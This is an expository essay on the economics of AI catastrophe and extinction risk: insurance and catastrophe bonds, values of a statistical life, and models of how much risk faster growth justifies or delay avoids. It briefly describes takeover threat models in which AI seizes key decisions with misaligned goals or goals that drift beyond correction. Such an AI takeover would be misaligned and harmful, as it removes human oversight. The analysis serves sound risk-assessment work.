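All these calculations begin with a scenario that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses catastrophes that have not happened and that analysts have not yet imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. An agency would publish both, then commission the next round. The US government already does something similar for terrorism insurance by asking insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks.

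The scenario writers and the underwriters are kept separate because a vivid story can make an event seem likely. Someone who has spent weeks writing about a catastrophe is a poor judge of its probability, while an underwriter can read the same story and decide that the chance is close to zero. A detailed scenario also gives the underwriter specific steps to doubt, and may show where someone could interrupt the chain of events.

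Carpenter and colleagues model catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses that arrive at random. If one kind of event happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. A scenario with a 1-in-200 chance each year and a $400bn cost adds $2bn a year to the expected loss. An analyst who did not speculate systematically, and had a 25% chance of thinking of the scenario, would miss $1.5bn of that on average.

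Each new scenario can only add to this total, so part of any rise comes from people writing more scenarios. The scenarios also must not overlap, or the same disaster is counted twice. Carpenter and colleagues give no estimate for AI, and they acknowledge that their basic model treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack may quickly lead to others. There would also be no outcomes to test the underwriters' answers against.

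The very largest losses also make the average loss hard to estimate from past disasters. Suppose each disaster costs at least $1bn, and the chance that it costs more than *x* billion dollars is 1/*x*<sup>1.1</sup>. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The average loss is $11bn, and half of that average comes from the 1 disaster in 2,000 that costs more than $1 trillion. A record of 500 disasters would probably contain none of these. If the exponent were 2 instead of 1.1, the average would be $2bn. If it were 1, the average would be infinite and the expected loss would be no guide to decisions.

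Carpenter and colleagues say that their framework can handle extreme losses, and they cite insurance research on them. But their results assume that the average loss is finite and that the loss distribution has a moment-generating function. The example above meets the first condition but fails the second, as do other standard heavy-tailed distributions. Their method could therefore include more catastrophes in the calculation, but it does not settle how to average the losses from the worst ones.

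### Reading risk from insurance prices

Another approach lets investors with money at stake set the figure. A catastrophe bond pays investors a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too, with developers that score badly on an independent safety index paying higher interest.

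The coupon is not the probability of a disaster. Investors want to recover their expected loss and earn a premium for taking the risk:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

Past bonds have had risk multiples of about 2 to 5. For AI, the proposal assumes an expected annual loss of 2% of the invested money and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10–14%. The 2% is the proposal's guess and doesn't come from market prices. If such a bond traded with a 12% coupon, the implied expected loss would be 2% assuming a multiple of 5, but 4% assuming a multiple of 2.

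The multiple for AI would probably be high. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI disaster large enough to trigger a payout would probably also sink AI shares, so investors would lose on the bond and their other holdings at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, it would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors dislike losses they cannot model, or that they doubt the wording of the payout conditions.

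A bond price also reflects only the disaster that the contract defines, and only up to the money set aside. According to the proposal, five major developers could initially support an estimated $350m to $500m of cover, which is less than 1% of the $67.9bn estimate of yearly cyber harm. Price movements might still be useful to a regulator, since a sudden rise in one developer's coupon would show that informed investors had become more worried.

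Ordinary liability insurance has a similar limit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, points out that a firm cannot pay for harm beyond its assets, and may expect the government to rescue it. The firm therefore has little reason to insure against harm above that level, so its premium will not reflect that harm. Trout also notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and that critics accuse insurers of underpricing risk to win customers. Trout proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly.

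Suppose an AI accident does $10bn of damage. Courts hold the developer liable for $6bn, because some victims cannot prove the cause and others live where they cannot sue. The developer's insurance policy pays at most $500m, so an analyst who looked only at insured losses would record 5% of the damage. The rest falls on the developer, the victims and perhaps taxpayers. To find it, the analyst would need surveys, hospital records and public accounts. These sources also miss some harms from misuse, such as the fear of people who were never attacked and the business that firms avoid because they no longer trust messages or payment requests. Insurance records count a death as the amount the policy pays or the court awards, which may be far from what people would pay to reduce the risk of it.

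## How is a risk to many lives, or to all, priced?

The invented release valued each expected death at $10m. That figure is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. It does not measure what a particular person's life is worth, or what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

### From wages to $10m a life

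Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, employers pay an extra $10m a year and one more worker dies on average:

VSL = payment ÷ change in risk = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10m

Purchases give the same kind of evidence. Someone who pays $50 for a helmet that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 200,000 has a VSL of at least $10m. Real jobs differ in more than danger, so economists compare the wages of many workers while holding education, experience and industry constant. The estimate will be wrong if workers misjudge the danger, or if the people who mind it least take the dangerous jobs. Economists can also ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European agencies on surveys.

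The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets this value at $14.2m, up from $9.1m for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, which draws on studies from 2009 to 2023, recommends $8.5m for the United States, $8.4m for the European Union and $2.7m for the world.

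The world figure is lower because poorer people can pay less for safety. Analysts usually extend a VSL from one country to another with a formula:

VSL there = VSL here × (income there ÷ income here)<sup>elasticity</sup>

An income elasticity of 1 means that VSL rises in proportion to income. If VSL is $10m in one country, it is then $1m in a country with a tenth of the income. With an elasticity of 1.5, the poorer country's VSL would be about $320,000, and with 0.5 it would be about $3.2m. The OECD recommends 1 as the default. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* estimates an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. It calculates an average VSL of $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4m in the richest. VSL also rises over time. Pega, Momen and colleagues, in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost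 analyses*, project that the world average will grow from 3.76 million international dollars in 2024 to 9.77 million in 2100, which would offset part of the discount on later deaths.

The choice of VSL can reverse a release decision. At $10m a life and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the invented release has a net value of −$45bn. At the OECD's world figure of $2.7m, the expected deaths cost $27bn instead of $100bn, and the net value rises to +$28bn.

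By default, the OECD uses different values for different countries, though it accepts a single value for some shared policies. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Equity, transferability and global application* (2026) argues against lowering the value for poorer countries in decisions that cross borders, because that would build global income inequality into safety decisions. The objection seems right for a model release, since many of the people at risk have no say in it and may gain little from it. But equal treatment does not determine the amount, since it is consistent with counting everyone at $2.7m or at $10m.

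Some officials would prefer not to price deaths. In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). When total benefits and harms are compared, leaving out the price of a death has the same effect as setting it at zero. The invented release would then be worth +$55bn no matter how likely the catastrophe was.

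### Jones on spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies VSL to the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. At $10m a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to 5–10% of income a year, before allowing for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

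Jones compares this with COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans in effect spent nearly 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to limit that risk. Jones concedes that nobody showed this was the right amount. An earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and implied that people would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

In the AI model, a person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. The risk of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. Surviving brings a future worth *V*, which the person discounts by β. At the best level of spending:

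*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the well-being a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the well-being they gain because that dollar makes survival slightly more likely. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, the condition becomes:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10m is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Their product is 1.8%, so the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is a little under 1.8%.

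The full calculation starts from a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk to 0.75%. With these values, and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. A simpler approximation gives 40%, but it leaves out the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310bn a year.

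These results seem inconsistent with the baseline's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP costs each person $85,000 and cuts their risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10m a life. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most per dollar, return only about 41 cents each. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model has people spend for ten years but compares that spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, so life looks ten times too valuable relative to the cost. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

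Safety spending may still be worthwhile. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other assumptions unchanged, the first dollars return about $2 each. The $100,000 figure is also unaffected, because it values a cut in risk and doesn't depend on what the cut costs. In a later presentation, Jones called $100bn a year easy to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which for a country of 340 million people breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, from 1% to 0.97%. Anyone who thinks good safety research could achieve that cut has reason to support the spending.

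### The ordinary case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley are more optimistic about what prevention can achieve. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these within a decade. They propose spending less than $400bn over ten years on vaccines, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, and assume that this would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

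Each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7m each, the lowest value in the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646bn, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the case for the package does not depend on concern for future generations. If the package instead cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8m and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

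The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of possible versions of the coming decade, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. The package would break even if it cut risk by about 0.06 points. In Jones's baseline, the same $400bn would cut AI risk by only about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for their three dangers together. The two analyses use similar values for a life, so they disagree mostly about how much each dollar spent reduces risk.

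The pandemic part of the argument has better evidence. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting its yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32bn a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

A developer can judge a restricted release in the same way, by treating it as spending on prevention. In the invented example, restricting the model gives up $36bn of benefits, net of misuse losses. If the chance of catastrophe under full release is 1 in 10,000, restriction saves 900 lives on average, at $40m each. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it saves 9,000 lives at $4m each, and restriction is worth doing because this is below the $10m VSL.

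### Two prices for human extinction

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the economic impact of human extinction at $543.5 trillion. They averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a 2004 estimate of $600 trillion by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000.

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, which proposes fines for risking extinction, instead multiplies 8.2 billion people by a VSL of $10m to get $82,000 trillion, about 150 times as much. The table's last column shows, for each price, the chance of extinction at which the expected loss would cancel the invented release's $55bn of other net benefits.

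| Basis | Price of extinction | Per person alive | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $487tn | $59,000 | 1 in 8,900 |
| Stix and colleagues' average | $543.5tn | $66,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Posner, $50,000 a life | $600tn | $73,000 | 1 in 10,900 |
| OECD world VSL, $2.7m | $22,000tn | $2.7m | 1 in 400,000 |
| US-style VSL, $10m | $82,000tn | $10m | 1 in 1.5 million |

A price based on world wealth includes the houses, factories and shares that people would leave behind but not their lives, so the death of someone who owned nothing would not change it. Posner does count lives, but at $50,000 each, a two-hundredth of the VSL that US agencies use. At that value, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion lives, more than are alive today. VSL-based prices measure what living people would pay for small cuts in their own risk. An analyst should not add world wealth to them, because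 people value survival partly for what their wealth lets them enjoy.

Stix and colleagues use the $543.5 trillion figure to place scenarios on a logarithmic severity scale from 0 to 100. It works well enough for that, since substituting $82,000 trillion would only move extinction from 100 to about 115. In a release decision, the same substitution multiplies the expected loss by 150. A VSL is the better basis for that decision, because the comparison is supposed to include what people would give up to stay alive.

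### From small risks to large ones

The $82,000 trillion is about 170 times the world's wealth, so nobody could pay it. *The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) defines VSL as a "local tradeoff rate" between money and the risk of death. It applies to small changes in risk and is a poor guide to the value of large ones.

A hypothetical example shows where the rate stops working. A person has $2m to live on for the rest of their life. Their well-being is 6 − ($2m ÷ wealth) if they live and zero if they die. These assumptions give them a VSL of $10m.

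| Risk of death | Risk × VSL | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 10% | $1m | $670,000 | $2.5m |
| 20% | $2m | $1m | No sum is enough |

Willingness to pay stays below the person's $2m, but willingness to accept has no finite value once the risk exceeds 1 in 6, because money can raise this person's well-being from 5 to at most 6. A release imposes a risk on people, so the compensation test uses the last column.

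For a single release, a standard VSL may be only slightly off. If a model adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction, each person faces a small risk, which a $10m VSL prices at $100 per person, or $820bn for the world. The VSL is less reliable for a long series of releases whose risks add up to several per cent. A regulator that priced each release separately at $10m a life would undervalue the combined risk.

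VSL also does not depend on whether people die separately or together. A certainty of 1,000 scattered deaths has the same price as a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10 million deaths. Each person's risk may be the same too, which is a good reason for equal prices. A regulator that counted catastrophic deaths double would choose to prevent an expected 1,000 catastrophic deaths rather than 1,900 scattered ones. But 10 million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals, break supply chains and leave many survivors without families. An analyst should add those losses separately rather than raise the price of each death.

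At $10m a life, a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would cost 99% as much as extinction, even though its survivors might rebuild and extinction would leave no future generations. Many people see a larger difference. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

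Jones includes future people by adding their well-being to *V*. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline result from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Even with the units corrected, this would justify spending nearly 3% of GDP a year. Counting trillions of possible descendants would justify almost any sacrifice, and Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could sustain such a policy. They would instead count what living citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American paid $5 a year, that would fund $1.65bn a year of measures such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. This approach stays within ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it values future people only as much as living people care about them.

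### The dismal theorem

All these prices require expected loss to be finite. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that it might not be, a result he called the dismal theorem.

An extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In Jones's model, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. To find the expected value of one more dollar after a disaster, an analyst multiplies its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and adds the results. The total is finite if each further tenfold fall is 1/200 as likely as the last, because each term is then half the one before. If each further fall is instead 1/50 as likely, the terms double and the total grows without limit.

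Weitzman argued that ignorance can produce the second pattern. Because the record is limited, nobody can rule out that outcomes vary far more widely than they have so far. Averaging over the possible spreads turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a heavy-tailed distribution, whose extremes dominate the total. Society should then give up almost everything it has today to secure a little consumption in the worst case.

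Assuming a minimum level of consumption makes the total finite, as Weitzman recognised, but the total then depends on the minimum, which an analyst cannot determine from any data. In the 1/50 example, the terms add up to 14 times the value of a dollar today if consumption cannot fall below a thousandth of its present level, and to 126 times if it cannot fall below a millionth.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem needs both very fat tails and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition fits poorly with everyday behavior, since people accept small risks of death for modest rewards. Robert Pindyck pointed out the same year that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange later noted that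 the theorem concerns a dollar certain to arrive in the disaster. Real precautions can fail, so even if that dollar is infinitely valuable, it does not follow that people would pay an infinite amount for any actual precaution.

The theorem would also be of little help in choosing between release options, because withholding a model can have a fat tail of losses too, for example if the model might have helped stop a pandemic. If both options have infinite expected losses, the difference between those losses is undefined. Putting a finite price on extinction avoids this by capping the worst loss, but when the tail is fat, much of the expected loss comes from outcomes near the cap. The choice between a cap of $544 trillion and one of $82,000 trillion can then affect the result more than anything known about the model.

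## How much risk of extinction would faster growth justify?

Some economists ask how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring, comparing well-being directly instead of putting a dollar price on extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a choice between advanced AI, which speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and a slower path without that danger. For both options, he assumes that a single growth rate can describe what AI does for people, which is hard to measure when AI changes prices.

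### A risk that society can stop taking

In Jones's first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of extinction. A planner who wants the highest expected well-being chooses the number of years, *T*. Survivors then keep their higher consumption forever. If *u*(*c*) is the yearly well-being from consuming *c*, and death counts as zero, the planner maximises:

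*e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>)

The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is the well-being of survivors. One more year of AI adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to well-being and puts *u*(*c*) at risk with probability δ. The planner should therefore keep going as long as:

*v*(*c*) ≤ *g* ÷ δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones spreads a VSL of $10m over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, *g* ÷ δ is 5, which is already below *v*, so the planner should shut it down immediately. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, and the planner should run the AI until *v* rises to 10. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

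How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure curvature with the risk-aversion coefficient, γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With today's consumption set to 1, these functions all give *v* = 6 today:

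- γ = 1 (log utility): *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*
- γ = 2: *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*
- γ = 3: *u*(*c*) = 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²)

| γ | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold. The planner accepts a 1-in-3 chance of extinction to reach that level. With γ at 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

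People with different incomes should also disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%. These figures assume that everyone shares in the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) points out that ordinary households cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies, so they cannot insure themselves against being displaced. They may therefore want to veto AI development that passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

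### The cut-off for a single gamble

Jones's second model has a one-off risk, which society faces at the moment it adopts the AI. If *U*<sub>0</sub> is total well-being on the slow path and *U*<sub>AI</sub> is total well-being with AI that turns out safe, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × *U*<sub>AI</sub> is greater than *U*<sub>0</sub>. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

δ* = 1 − *U*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *U*<sub>AI</sub>

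In the simplest case, consumption stays at 1 forever without AI and jumps immediately to *k* with it. The cut-off is then 1 − *u*(1) ÷ *u*(*k*), which gives these results with the three functions above:

| What AI does to consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Doubles it | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
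| Makes it infinite | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

With γ at 2, well-being can never exceed 7, and people today are at 6, so no gain in consumption justifies an extinction risk above 1 in 7. Under log utility, well-being has no ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones's own cut-offs are lower because the slow path also grows, at 2% a year. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds a 1% yearly death rate. With γ at 2, total well-being is then:

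*U* = 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + growth rate)

This comes to 325 for 2% growth and 341.7 for 10% growth, so the cut-off is 4.9%. It would be 12% if the economy did not grow without AI. The cut-off is 35% when γ is close to 1, and 1.9% when γ is 3. A forum post that extends the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, also adds 2% growth outside AI to the first model. In one of its cases, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15.

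Most estimates of γ are above 1, and Jones finds it unappealing that log utility would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption. Both are good reasons to prefer the lower cut-offs. But the estimates of γ are based on how people respond to ordinary changes in income and interest rates, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption.

### When AI also lengthens lives

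The low cut-offs come from assuming that AI only makes people richer. If it also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double to 200 years. The first term in the formula for *U* would rise from 7 ÷ 0.02 to 7 ÷ 0.015. The cut-off would rise from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so curvature hardly reduces this benefit.

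A selfish person who discounts their own future by 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying gets exactly these cut-offs from the same calculation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also counts only people who are already alive, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and under many assumptions it favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

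Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the cut-off. Jones lowers the discount rate to −0.45% (after allowing for births) and assumes that safe AI would make consumption infinite. With γ at 2, the cut-off falls from 7% to 3% if AI does not affect mortality, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% depends on counting a permanently faster-growing population as a benefit, so someone who cares about how well people live, not how many there are, has no reason to accept it.

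These results also treat the slow path as safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people face some risk each year of destroying themselves, until they are rich enough to invest heavily in safety. Faster growth raises the yearly risk but can lower the total, because it shortens the dangerous period. In Jones's formula, if the slow path carried a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction that AI would remove, the 4.9% cut-off would rise to 9.6%. If that chance were 0.01%, the cut-off would be only 5.4%. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on a fairly high risk from other causes and a reason to think AI would reduce it.

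### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend the comparison to extinction that comes later or becomes more likely over time. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. It leads to extinction in two ways:

p(doom) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>

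The four probabilities are the chances that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over the most important decisions, that its goals conflict with human well-being from the start, and that initially good goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If each is 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. If AI never takes over, people survive but human decisions limit growth. The best outcome, called "cornucopia", is a takeover by AI whose goals are good and stay good.

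Without a takeover, consumption grows 1.75% a year. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner with a 3% discount rate would accept for faster growth.

| Growth after takeover | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer the case with 30% growth and γ at 1.5, which gives a cut-off of 0.28%. In that case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk rose with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never develop the technology. With γ at 2, the planner would reject it over a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, even if there were no later risk.

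A lower discount rate makes the planner less willing to accept extinction in the distant future. Its effect on immediate risk depends on the curvature of the utility function. With log utility and 30% growth, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. With γ at 1.5, the same cut lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because slower growth eventually brings people close to the same ceiling of well-being, so arriving sooner matters less to a patient planner.

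The 0.28% is far below Jones's cut-offs mainly because of a questionable assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence, which would mean someone spending $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With γ at 1.5, such a person already has 99.5% of the maximum well-being that consumption could provide. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. At consumption of $40,000 a year, that is about $17m.

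If the same formula uses Jones's value of 6, the cut-off rises from 0.28% to about 16%. A 16% cut-off still rules out the gamble for anyone who shares the more pessimistic expert estimates, but it no longer requires the technology to be almost perfectly safe.

### Paying to avoid the gamble

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the risk and get cornucopia for certain. They use the term equivalent variation (EV) for the share of consumption that people could keep each year and be as well off as they would be with the risk. With log utility, reducing consumption to a share EV in every year changes total well-being by ln(EV) ÷ ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. Setting the two situations equal gives:

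EV = *e*<sup>−ρ(*W*<sub>A</sub> − *W*<sub>R</sub>)</sup>

*W*<sub>A</sub> is well-being in cornucopia and *W*<sub>R</sub> is expected well-being with the risk. WTP is the remaining share, 1 − EV. This is what people would pay every year, as a share of consumption, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction:

| Growth after takeover | Discount rate 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 71% | 69% |
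| 10% | 87% | 76% | 72% |
| 30% | 98% | 87% | 81% |

People's willingness to pay to avoid extinction risk rises with growth because they have more to lose, and falls with the discount rate because they care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up almost everything when γ is above 1. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 25% of their consumption each year to avoid even a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years.

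These payments would come out of fast-growing incomes. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so giving up 87% of it every year would set consumption back by about seven years. That delay seems reasonable in exchange for removing a 10% chance of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with today's small budgets for AI safety and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". They may be right, but willingness to pay does not show this, because their model leaves out how much each dollar of spending reduces the danger.

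### What a delay would have to achieve

Society could also delay adopting AI. A year's delay gives up a year of fast growth, but it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction enough. Under Jones's assumptions of 2% growth without AI and 10% with it, the delay would have to cut a small one-off risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points with log utility, or 0.2 points with γ at 2. If AI would also halve mortality, the threshold with γ at 2 rises to about 0.6 points, because people would die during the wait whom AI could have saved. Delay can have a further benefit if people use the time to learn how dangerous the AI is.

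A pause that reduces risk only slightly may not be worth it. *‘The AI Dilemma’* considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk of running AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger reduction.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what the extra time might buy. A lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Some of the danger comes from keeping a powerful model in use, so it grows with every month of waiting. The rest comes from training a stronger model, and is the same however long the training takes. Safety research reduces both. The value of a month's delay is:

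knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead − danger of waiting

Danger here means cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. In Gan's main scenario, labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. The chance of catastrophe is 75%, so *H* is 1.386. At the start, a month's delay reduces *H* by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 72%. The benefit of delay falls over time and turns negative after nearly 16 months, when the current model is already dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to prevent.

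One plan in Gan's model puts all of the lab's computing power into safety research for a year and then develops AI on the original schedule, a year late. The lab's computing power quadruples during the wait, so development initially needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. The plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The chance stays at 8% even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the main scenario assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no plan that delays development by a year or less can keep the monthly danger below Gan's limit.

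A lab can also do more safety research without slowing development by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), doing this early in the period reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%.

The inputs to these models are judgements, mostly taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. But the break-even figures above are small. With log utility and a 5% chance of extinction, a year's delay would need to reduce that chance by only about a seventh to be worthwhile.

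### When developers race

A planner can choose to delay, but competing developers may not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who would both suffer from a catastrophe. If deployment costs *I* and goes safely with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each player *D*, a planner deploys only when the value of the technology exceeds:

(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

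With *I* at $10bn, *D* at $100bn and π at 90%, the threshold is about $33bn. A player who counted only its own loss would replace 2*D* with *D* and deploy at about $22bn.

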